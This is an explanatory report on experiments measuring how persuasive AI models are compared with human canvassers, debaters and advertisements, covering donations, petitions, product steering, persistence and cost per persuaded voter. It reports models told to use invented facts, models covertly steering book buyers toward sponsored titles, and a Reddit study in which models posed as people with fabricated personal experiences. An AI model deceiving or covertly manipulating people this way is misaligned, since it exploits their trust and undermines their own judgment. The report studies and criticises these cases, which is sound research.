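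Across 13 groups of humans and models, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). R² was about the same among humans alone and among models alone. In a separate analysis of individual conversations, the difference between models and humans was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of claims. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

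This is strong evidence that the number of claims and persuasion are correlated, but it doesn't prove that claims cause the whole lead. The 13 groups also differed in skill, preparation, message length and speed. Good debaters may make more claims and choose better examples, answer objections more directly and write more clearly. People who are already being persuaded may stay longer and hear more claims, in which case persuasion would partly cause the higher count. Averaging over groups also hides most of the differences between individuals, so an R² of 0.89 doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

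Random assignment in the *Science* experiments helps because the researchers chose the models' instructions rather than letting persuaders choose their own style. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce larger effects, and each additional claim corresponded to an increase of about 0.3 pp. The correlation was 0.77, but with a wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions. But an instruction to provide evidence probably also changes a model's tone and structure. A more conclusive experiment would randomly vary the number of claims while keeping message length, speed and quality of argument the same.

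If claims do cause persuasion, each additional one probably adds less than the last. At 0.3 pp per claim, the 25 claims that the restriction removed would have added 7.5 pp, but the models lost only about 4 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little, that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or that people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last two would both produce diminishing returns.

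These figures also suggest that a model would need better claims, not just more of them, to double the coached debaters' effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 pp, or 2.6 pp for each doubling. At that rate, reaching 19.4 pp, twice the debaters' effect, would take about 170 claims. At the unrestricted models' usual length per claim, that would be about 8,500 words, or 35 minutes of reading. This estimate is extrapolated from only two conditions.

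### True and false claims

Accuracy seems to matter little to how persuasive a claim is. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. The number of accurate claims predicted the effects less well than the total number of claims (an R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89). Persuadees also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with persuadees' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

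In the *Science* experiments, a fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to make models less accurate. When told to provide information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. The Institute says the results don't imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive.

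The researchers also told Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information. This did not make it significantly more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. The evidence supports the view that false claims work about as well as true ones when people can't check them, but it doesn't show that a persuader needs them.

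### Is it fair to slow the model down?

One view is that speed is part of a model's ability, so the right comparison is the unrestricted one, in which the model leads the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points. Nobody would slow a calculator to human speed before comparing its arithmetic with a person's, and a campaign using a model would not make it wait 92 seconds before replying.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* argues that models are likely to become more persuasive because their range of knowledge and speed keep improving. Their knowledge may well improve, but more speed would add little in text conversations. Models already reply in under a second, and the persuadee's reading speed and patience now limit how much information a model can deliver.

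The opposing view is that a test of skill should give both sides the same conditions. The unrestricted comparison can't show whether a model chose better arguments or just had room for more of them. The restricted comparison suggests that the extra room accounted for most of the model's advantage over coached debaters.

Comparing models and humans under "the same conditions" can mean several things. Hackenburg and colleagues matched the average message length and delay, and found a tie between the models and the debaters. Matching total words might have slightly favoured the debaters, while matching only the persuadee's time would probably leave the models ahead. Instead of restricting the models, researchers could also have helped the debaters send more text in the same time, for example by letting them paste in prepared passages and type while they waited for a reply.

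The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A charity deciding whether to use a model or hire people to write to supporters should use the unrestricted result, because it needs to know which works better under normal conditions. A researcher asking whether models understand people better than debaters do needs the restricted result. A platform considering limits on chatbots needs both, since comparing them shows what such limits might achieve. In Study 2, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters under the restriction but kept about 70% of their persuasive effect.

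Whether throughput explains the models' lead may matter most for spoken conversations, where both sides can speak at about the same speed. If it does, the lead should shrink in speech, even without artificial limits. At 150 words a minute, the unrestricted models' 1,900 words would take nearly 13 minutes to say, while a coached debater, who wrote only about 32 words a minute, could speak almost five times as fast.

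## Donations, actions and lasting effects

A participant can report more support for a policy by moving a slider from 40 to 55, without having to give any money or vote, and may have forgotten the conversation a week later. People also fail to act on views they sincerely hold, because they are busy or because nobody asks them at the right moment.

Ratings can also rise without any change of view, when participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Subtracting the control group's change doesn't remove it, because people in that group have an unrelated chat and can't tell from it which answer would please the researchers. If a model's aim is more obvious than a human's, for example because it lists dozens of facts on one side, demand effects could widen its measured lead. When a study asks for a donation or a signature, participants have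 to give up money or put their name to something to please the researchers, though some may still give in order to look generous.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations. Each participant had one text conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, a model that discussed something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. About 2,900 people took part, and the median conversation with a persuader lasted five turns and 10 minutes.

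The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the canvassers, who came from the British firm AppcoUK. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. The canvassers' pay and prizes were the same as in the policy experiment. While the canvassers drew on their experience, the researchers told Claude to use a single strategy, explaining in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves. An earlier experiment had found this effective for changing behaviour.

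Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points (pp) of the £1 bonus compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp. Each percentage point is a penny per person. The ratio of the two effects is 3.2, which is why the paper describes AI as more than three times as effective. The first version of the paper, posted in June 2026, gave effects of 17.2 and 6.4 pp, a ratio of 2.7, and so described AI as nearly three times as effective. Almost all of the change is in the estimate for Claude. Neither ratio is precise, since the interval for the canvassers' effect in the first version ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pp.

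"Three times as effective" compares increases in donations over the control group, not total donations. Everyone could donate, including people in the control group, and whatever people would have given anyway brings the ratio of total donations closer to 1. The paper's main text gives effects but not the average donation in each group, so the table shows the totals for three possible control averages.

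| If the control group gave | After a canvasser | After Claude | Ratio of total donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20p | 26.6p | 41.3p | 1.6 |
| 40p | 46.6p | 61.3p | 1.3 |
| 60p | 66.6p | 81.3p | 1.2 |

The effect ratio is 3.2 in every row. The ratio a charity should use depends on what would happen without a conversation. Everyone in the experiment had the chance to give, so the effects measure what a conversation adds to a simple request. Without a doorstep canvasser, people usually receive no request and give nothing. Everything the canvasser collects therefore counts as the canvasser's effect, and the ratio of total donations may be a better guide to how a model would compare with a canvasser.

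The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with Claude than with the canvassers (95% interval 2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pp higher (10.0 to 15.8), or about 13p. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of people gave after talking with a canvasser and that these donors gave 60p on average, which is 48p per person. With Claude, 86% would give an average of 72.9p, or 62.7p per person. The difference of 14.7p equals the gap between the two published effects, and about 10p of it comes from larger gifts. In this example, Claude would have only 1.08 times as many donors as the canvassers, even though its effect on the money raised is 3.2 times as large.

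The result for the share of donors is easier to interpret than the 12.9 pp difference in how much donors gave. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not necessarily the donors within them, because Claude may have persuaded a different kind of person to give. If its additional donors gave only small sums, they lowered its average, and the 12.9 pp understates how much Claude increased other people's gifts. If they were unusually generous, the figure overstates it.

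Persuadees also rated their partner on seven ways a conversation might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion or making people expect to regret doing nothing. They rated Claude higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. The gap was largest, at 15.0 points, for forming a definite plan to act. Claude may have used several techniques without being told to. But persuadees also enjoyed talking with Claude more, and people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it highly.

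In an earlier experiment on policy questions, canvassers from the same firm competed against the models, and the effect ratio was about 1.9. The higher ratio for donations doesn't show that models have a greater advantage in changing behaviour than opinions, because the policy experiment averaged over several models, while the donation experiment used only the one that had performed best, and both ratios are uncertain. The stakes in the donation experiment were also low, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than agreeing to a large or regular payment from one's own account.

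Language models may have this kind of advantage even without a live conversation. In two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), participants gave more of their bonus money in response to donation appeals written by language models than to appeals written by people.

### Whether effects on opinions predict effects on actions

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. Its conclusions would still help predict behaviour if the methods that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models tried to persuade each participant outside the control group to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature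 counted only if the person entered their name and email address in a pop-up window and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 pp. In the second, which used different instructions and some newer models, the increase was 19.7 pp. The effect depended on the action. Participants in the first experiment could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and persuasion raised the average donation by 4.9 pp of the bonus, or 8p. This is much less than Claude's effect on donations to Save the Children, but the models here were mainly trying to persuade people to sign.

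Another test measured effort by letting participants click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for the organisation. Persuasion added an average of 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. At the end, participants could move the money they had raised to a different charity, and those who had talked with a persuasive model were 11.3 pp more likely to leave it where it was. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so the results can't show whether a model is twice as effective as a person at getting signatures.

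The researchers then compared different ways of persuading. The first experiment had 15 conditions, each combining a model with a type of instruction, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. For each condition or strategy, they separately estimated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. They also asked people how much they had learned.

| Correlation between | First experiment | Second experiment |
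|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Amount learned and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Amount learned and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The first row provides no evidence that the methods that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. It is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because each correlation comes from a handful of conditions. Rough 95% intervals for the correlations are −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies in the second experiment also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so errors in estimating them could easily hide a moderate relationship.

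Telling a model to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still increased signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model choose freely among all the others, which included helping people plan when and how they would act and leading them through a series of small commitments.

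The effects on opinion came mainly from people who had not previously supported the petition, while the effects on signing came mainly from people who had. Political scientists call winning over non-supporters persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. Facts may give an unconvinced person a reason to reconsider, while a supporter already has reasons and may only need a prompt to act. A model could therefore be twice as good as a human at persuasion without being twice as good at mobilisation.

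These findings make it risky to apply the multiples from the policy experiments to behaviour. The models' lead on policy questions seemed to depend on how many factual claims they made, and such claims did less to produce signatures. Claude nevertheless raised much more money than the canvassers. It was instructed to give facts about what a donation achieves rather than about the problem. This may have helped, but the experiment had no condition in which Claude worked without this instruction.

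### Steering people towards a product

A shopping experiment reduces demand effects, because people who don't notice an attempt to influence them can't adjust their behaviour to please the researchers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books at the top, and others talked with one of five models about what to read.

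When a model tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did so, 2.7 times the 22.4% among people who used the search page. This figure does not show how models compare with human persuaders, because the model was compared with a position on a page rather than with a human bookseller.

It isn't an effect ratio either, because a fifth of the books were sponsored and about 20% of people would choose one by chance. The model raised the share about 41 pp above that level and the search page raised it only 2.4 pp, a ratio of 17. The search page's effect was not statistically significant, so the true ratio could be far higher or meaningless. A better comparison is with people who used the same chat but whose model listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. Of them, 26.8% chose a sponsored book. Active persuasion therefore added 34.4 pp, which the chat format cannot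 explain.

Only 22.3% of the people a model actively tried to persuade reported noticing any bias, so a wish to please the researchers probably explains little of the effect. Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books lowered the share who chose a sponsored book to 55.5%, not a significant change. When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the share fell to 40.7%, still well above the share for neutral descriptions.

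Besides praising sponsored books, the models described them in an average of 67 more words and often added warnings or reservations about the alternatives. Conversations with more of these reservations were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the models chose when to use them, so this doesn't prove that the reservations caused the choice. A human bookseller on commission could use the same methods, and an experiment that included human booksellers would show whether the models use them more effectively.

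To see how much people wanted the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues let each participant keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that persuasion produced conviction, since people did not abandon the books a model had steered them towards. Another explanation is that most participants never cared much about their choice, which would have made it easier to redirect. About two-thirds took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Nobody spent their own money, so the experiment is better evidence of whether a model can change which product people pick than of whether it can make them buy.

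After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those whom a model had tried to persuade, and by a statistically non-significant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

### Effects after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues measured participants' views on the policy questions again, 5 to 10 months (median 10) after the original conversations.

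| | Straight after the conversation | At the follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' effect | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 15% |
| Humans' effect | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |
| Models' lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 27% |
| Effect ratio | 1.8 | 4.8 | n/a |

The ratio of the models' effect to the humans' rose from less than 2 to 4.8 at the follow-up, even though the models' lead shrank by almost three-quarters and most of their own effect disappeared. The ratio rose only because the humans' effect fell almost to zero. That remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the ratio of 4.8 is close to meaningless. If the humans' true effect was 1 pp, the models' effect of 1.9 pp was 1.9 times as large, but if it was 0.1 pp, the models' effect was 19 times as large. The remaining lead of 1.5 pp is more useful for planning a campaign.

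The fade is consistent with the *Science* experiments of 2025, in which about 40% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. Those experiments used other topics and an older model, so the two results aren't points on the same curve. But given both results, effects measured straight after a conversation are unlikely to predict much about opinions a year later.

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data, but they did not preregister the follow-up. This gave them more freedom to choose its timing and analysis after seeing the first results. Selective reporting is unlikely to explain the fade, since the fade makes the models look less powerful. The lack of preregistration is a better reason for caution about the small lead that remained.

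Dropout is a bigger problem when a study measures effects after ten months rather than ten minutes. If people who had enjoyed talking with a model were more willing to return and more likely to keep their new opinion, the models' remaining effect would look too large. In the original donation experiment, only 3.5% of the persuadees who had found a partner gave no usable result, and this share did not differ significantly between the groups. This is reassuring about the donations people made at the time, but it doesn't show who came back later.

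The researchers also followed up the donation experiment after 4.5 months and could not detect a difference in donations. The charity still keeps the money people gave the first time. For a single gift or a signature, persuasion only needs to last until the person acts, which may be a few seconds. For a monthly donation, it has to last through every later chance to cancel. A vote falls somewhere between the two, depending on when the campaign talks with people. The effect needs to last only one night if they talk the evening before the election, but a conversation in the spring may have lost most of its effect by the autumn.

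## Reach, cost and evidence from real use

A campaign that wants to change many minds needs people to talk with as well as a persuasive partner for them. Its total influence is

total influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share that lasts

A message reaches someone when it appears in front of them, and they engage if they watch it, read it or reply. The effect per person is the persuasive effect among those who engage. In an invented example, a team of human persuaders has half a model's effect per person but reaches four times as many people.

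| | People reached | Share who engage | Effect per person | Share that lasts | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10,000 | 50% | 8 pp | 40% | 160 |
| Human team | 40,000 | 50% | 4 pp | 40% | 320 |

Of the 10,000 people the model reaches, 5,000 engage. An effect of 8 percentage points among them adds 400 supporters, and 160 of them remain if 40% of the effect lasts. The team has twice the model's total influence even though the model is twice as persuasive, because total influence includes reach and the persuasion rate measures only the effect of the message.

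In practice the four terms affect one another. A campaign usually reaches the people most interested in the subject first, so the share who engage tends to fall as the audience grows. The effect per person may also rise or fall.

### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have focused on persuasiveness when exposure matters more. Widely seen online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. An average message that many people see will therefore usually have more influence than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

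The experiments in earlier sections support what he says about persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues' models had between 1.4 and 2.7 times the effect of the human groups. In the study of single messages by 24 models, the average effect was 5.8 pp and the standard deviation between messages was about 3.4 pp. A message two standard deviations above the average would therefore be only about 2.2 times as persuasive as a typical one. A typical message that reached 100 times the usual audience would have about 45 times the total effect of that more persuasive message with the usual audience.

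But Tappin compares how much each factor varies, not how much a campaign can change it. A party can switch to a more persuasive model, but it can't make its next video go viral. If it has a fixed list of phone numbers and a steady response rate, doubling the effect per person doubles its influence, as doubling the list would. Counts of exposure may also exaggerate the differences in audience, since a platform can record a view when someone scrolls past.

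Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about politics in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, however much of it AI produces, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale. They think AI will matter most where production or monitoring was the obstacle, for instance by helping groups with few resources do what only larger organisations could do before. They also worry that governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the models. People would encounter those narratives while using a model for something else, so governments would not need a campaign to win their attention.

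### What it costs to persuade a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of both getting people's attention and changing their minds. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published the paper. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the paper's main result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The 2025 preprint, which sets out each step, gives the upper figure as $74.

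The effects come from two experiments on Prolific. In the first, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the model both argued that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. In the paper's main text, each raised the share who agreed by about 13 pp immediately and about 5 pp a month later. The appendix gives higher figures for the same question, 15.5 pp for the chatbot and 15.7 pp for the video, falling to 6.9 and 7.0 pp after five weeks. The effect ratio is about 1 on either set of figures.

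The second experiment replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and covered three issues. Averaged over the issues, the effects of the advertisements and the chatbot differed by 0.1 pp, with a standard error of 1 pp. On a finer five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly but significantly better. The chatbot changed views more than the advertisements did on the minimum wage (12.5 pp against 9.7) but less on which toilets transgender people may use (6.0 pp against 9.8).

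The human side of this comparison is a recorded advertisement, which professionals can write, film and edit until it works, but which cannot answer questions. The tie is therefore useful to a campaign choosing between chatbots and advertisements, but it is little evidence of how the same chatbots would do against a canvasser.

To estimate how many people would talk to a chatbot, Chen and colleagues advertised a conversation with one on Meta's social networks. The advertisements cost $199.74, reached 14,523 accounts, and led to 650 clicks and 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about $0.05 to run the model, or $3.68 in total. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the 55 conversations would persuade fewer than three people, at about $74 per persuaded voter.

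A second set of advertisements offered people $1 to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 102 wrote at least one message. The advertising and gift cards cost $264.35, which comes to $2.64 per conversation with the cost of running the model added. Of the people who opened the chat, 59% wrote nothing, and only 73 of the 102 who wrote anything sent two or more messages. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

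Recruiting people through Prolific was the cheapest method, at $2.39 per conversation.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, the same with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

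The advertisement's assumed effect is 100 times smaller than the chatbot's, although the two did equally well in the experiments. Participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, unlike viewers at home. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and did not discount the chatbot's effect.

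This assumption affects the result more than any other. If a view costs $0.05 and the laboratory effect is 5 percentage points, the cost per voter persuaded by advertising is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives.

| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot, no discount | Chatbot, same discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $48–74 | $4,780–7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $48–74 | $341–526 |
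| 60% | $1.70 | $48–74 | $80–123 |

Advertising is cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot if it keeps slightly more than 2% of its laboratory effect, and about seven times cheaper if it keeps 14%. The right discount for a chatbot probably lies between the last two columns. It should be smaller than the discount for a video, because someone who types replies is clearly giving the conversation some attention. But it is unlikely to be zero, because when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta.

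The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of advertising. The researchers used $50 per 1,000 views, which practitioners told them was the going rate in the 2024 election. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10, and at those prices an advertisement would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if 99% of its effect disappeared. By contrast, replacing the 5 pp effect with the appendix's 7 pp would lower every cost by nearly a third and leave the ranking unchanged.

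A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is someone who agrees with a policy on a survey about a month later. The $48 figure is not the cost of gaining a vote, because agreement about college fees may never affect how that person votes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that advertising is much easier to scale. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, whereas talking with all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 American users would persuade 5,500. Their estimate for Meta fits this conclusion less well. Showing the paid advertisement to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and persuade 57,000 people. That is 0.044% of the people reached, close to YouTube's 0.05%. However, the Meta estimate assumes that the whole country would respond like the first 8,253 people, and the number persuaded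 through YouTube would be about 294,000 with the experts' median discount.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Three of the same researchers repeated the comparison in August 2025 with newer models and 12,988 participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that four models raised support for the college-fees policy by an average of 20.3 pp and a short video raised it by 13.5 pp, which gives an effect ratio of 1.5.

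The researchers attribute the change from a tie to a clear lead to the models' improvement, but the figures suggest that the gap opened because the video did worse. In the earlier experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised support for this policy by 20.3 pp and a short video raised it by 19.1 pp. In the later one, the models' average effect stayed at Claude's earlier level, while the video's effect fell. The samples were different, so chance or a different mix of people could account for part of the drop.

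On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate of its effect from an earlier experiment. They reweighted that estimate to match the new participants, which reduced it from 9.7 pp to 5.9 pp. The models' effect was 13.6 pp, which is 1.4 times the advertisement's effect before reweighting and 2.3 times after it. Whether the models were twice as persuasive therefore depends on the reweighting.

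The same paper also suggests that telling a model to supply facts does not make every model more persuasive. In a second experiment, with 6,157 people, this instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little (20.3 pp against 17.4 with a plain instruction to persuade) but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 pp.

A lead of 1.5 to 1 would help a campaign's budget by cutting the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter from $48–74 to about $32–49. There is far more uncertainty about how much of an advertisement's effect remains outside the laboratory, which could be anywhere from 1% to 60%.

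### When conversation becomes cheap

One reason to expect a large effect anyway is that human persuaders are scarce. Conversations persuade people more than single messages do, but campaigns have always had to ration them because each one occupies a trained person. Simon, who thinks attention will limit what AI can achieve, accepts that persuasion no longer needs as many "messy and costly humans". In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article for the think tank AEI, Bailey and Torres (2025) expect customised chatbots to give poorer campaigns a form of personal contact that used to require a large budget and staff. They put spending on online political advertising in the 2024 American elections at $1.9 billion, so there is plenty of money to redirect if conversations turn out to work better.

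*Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that opinions have usually spread from person to person, but that an AI system that could talk directly with millions of people at once might change mass opinion much faster, with almost no humans involved in the persuading.

The model's cost advantage shrinks once the cost of finding people to talk with is included. Suppose a human persuader costs $20 an hour and holds four conversations in that time, or $5 each, while the model costs $0.05 per conversation, 100 times less. If finding each person costs another $3.63, as it did on Meta, the totals are $8.63 and $3.68, so the human costs only 2.3 times as much. If the model is also twice as persuasive, the human costs 4.7 times as much per person persuaded, which is still a large difference.

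Speed may matter more than price. A million conversations would take these human persuaders 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working full time for a year. A campaign that wanted them all in the week before an election could not hire and train enough people at any realistic wage, but a model could hold them all if enough voters agreed to talk.

The attention bottleneck is also much weaker for a company whose chatbot people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbots in March 2025. If 1% of them discussed a policy on a given day and the chatbots shifted support by a lasting 5 pp, about 60,000 people would change their minds without any advertising, slightly more than the estimate for advertising to half of all American adults. The calculation shows what these companies could do, but it isn't evidence that any of them does it. The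 cost of reaching people, which seems to protect voters from an outside campaign, therefore offers little protection against a chatbot developer.

Opposing campaigns can also use cheap AI conversations. If two campaigns use equally persuasive models on the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out, and the side that gets more people to talk to its model will have the advantage.

### Chatbots in three national elections

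Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested conversations about real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful, rely on facts and adapt its arguments to each person's stated preferences. They ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

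AFP reported a shift towards Harris, which Bailey and Torres give as 3.9 points among likely Trump voters after about six minutes of conversation. Shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. The US shift may have been smaller because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump after three campaigns, but the experiments also differed in timing, participants and candidates.

Bailey and Torres also relay a comparison in which the American shift is roughly four times the effect of political advertisements. Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments, with other participants in other settings. Lin and colleagues did not show anyone an advertisement, so the ratio has no common control group, and part of it may reflect differences between the samples or the elections.

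The chatbot's effect was measured on people who had agreed to spend six minutes in a conversation and had to finish it, whereas television viewers may be out of the room when an advertisement comes on. "Four times" is therefore not a comparison with television advertising as voters actually receive it. Suppose an advertisement moves attentive viewers by 1 point and half of the people it reaches pay attention, so its average effect on those it reaches is 0.5 points. A chatbot moves people who talk with it by 3.9 points, but if only 1.2% of those who see the invitation accept, as with the paid advertisements on Meta, its average effect is about 0.05 points. The chatbot then has about four times the advertisement's effect on people who engage, but a tenth of its effect on people reached.

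A 30-second advertisement with a quarter of the effect also takes only a twelfth of the viewer's time, so it has three times the effect per minute.

The participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason why the effects might not carry over to real politics. It is unclear whether this made the measured effects too large or too small. A warning could make people resist, in which case a disguised chatbot would be more persuasive. But voters who know that a chatbot is meant to change their minds might refuse to talk to it, whereas the participants had already agreed to take part in a study.

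### A forum experiment without consent

The most famous multiple from outside the laboratory comes from an unpublished study. Over several months from late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used accounts that posed as ordinary users. Some comments contained false personal experience generated by the model, such as working as a trauma counsellor.

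The researchers counted deltas, which the forum's users award to comments that change their view. Their draft claimed that the models' comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Unlike many ratios of success rates, this one is measured from a meaningful zero, because a comment that nobody writes cannot earn a delta.

The human comparator is much weaker. Researchers can choose at random which posts a model answers, but not which people reply, how hard those people try or how soon they arrive. Hurried comments lower the human average, whereas effort doesn't vary across a model's replies. An early comment may also get more attention than a better one posted later. The multiple therefore compares the models with typical forum comments, and it might have been considerably smaller against people competing for a prize. A delta is also a public gesture that may acknowledge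 a good point on a minor matter, and people who post on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side.

Neither the forum's users nor its moderators had agreed to take part. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users and Reddit itself objected strongly, and the researchers said they would not publish the results. Other researchers therefore have no final paper or peer review to rely on. Unlike laboratory experiments, the study had an audience that did not know it was in an experiment. But it achieved this by deceiving people, so nobody should repeat it in the same form.

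### Campaign text messages

Political campaigns already hold lists of voters' phone numbers, so texting voters in the 2026 American midterm elections would be a natural use for a persuasive model. It would also be a good way to measure the model's persuasiveness, because a campaign can choose at random whom to text. Campaigns can most easily record messages sent and replies received, but these figures only measure reach and engagement. A campaign can get a high reply rate without changing anyone's mind, especially if most replies come from supporters or from people asking to be left alone.

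Measuring the average effect on everyone on a texting list is hard. If 2% of people reply and the conversation shifts their support by 5 pp, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.1 pp. With support close to 50%, a campaign would need nearly 4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance threshold. It would need only about 1,600 in each group if it waited for people to reply and then randomly assigned them to a persuasive conversation or an unrelated one. Estimating an effect ratio would also require a third group that talked with human volunteers. However, a campaign in the last weeks before an election has little reason to assign willing voters to a neutral chat.

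### How people judge AI outreach

People may also think less of a campaign for using AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a campaign contact and asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge it on six measures. The contact was about political issues that mattered to the participants. It came from either a human campaigner or a chatbot, and it aimed either to inform or to persuade.

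In both countries, people judged AI outreach more harshly than human outreach on five of the six measures. They found it less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaign contact and thought worse of the organisation responsible. Ratings were similarly worse for openly persuasive outreach than for informational outreach, whether an AI or a human conducted it.

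The sixth measure, willingness to take part, is the closest to the share of people who engage. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not report a consistent AI penalty on this measure. Their results are therefore better evidence that AI outreach could damage a campaign's reputation than that people would refuse to talk with a chatbot. Engagement could still fall later if people increasingly want to avoid campaigns.

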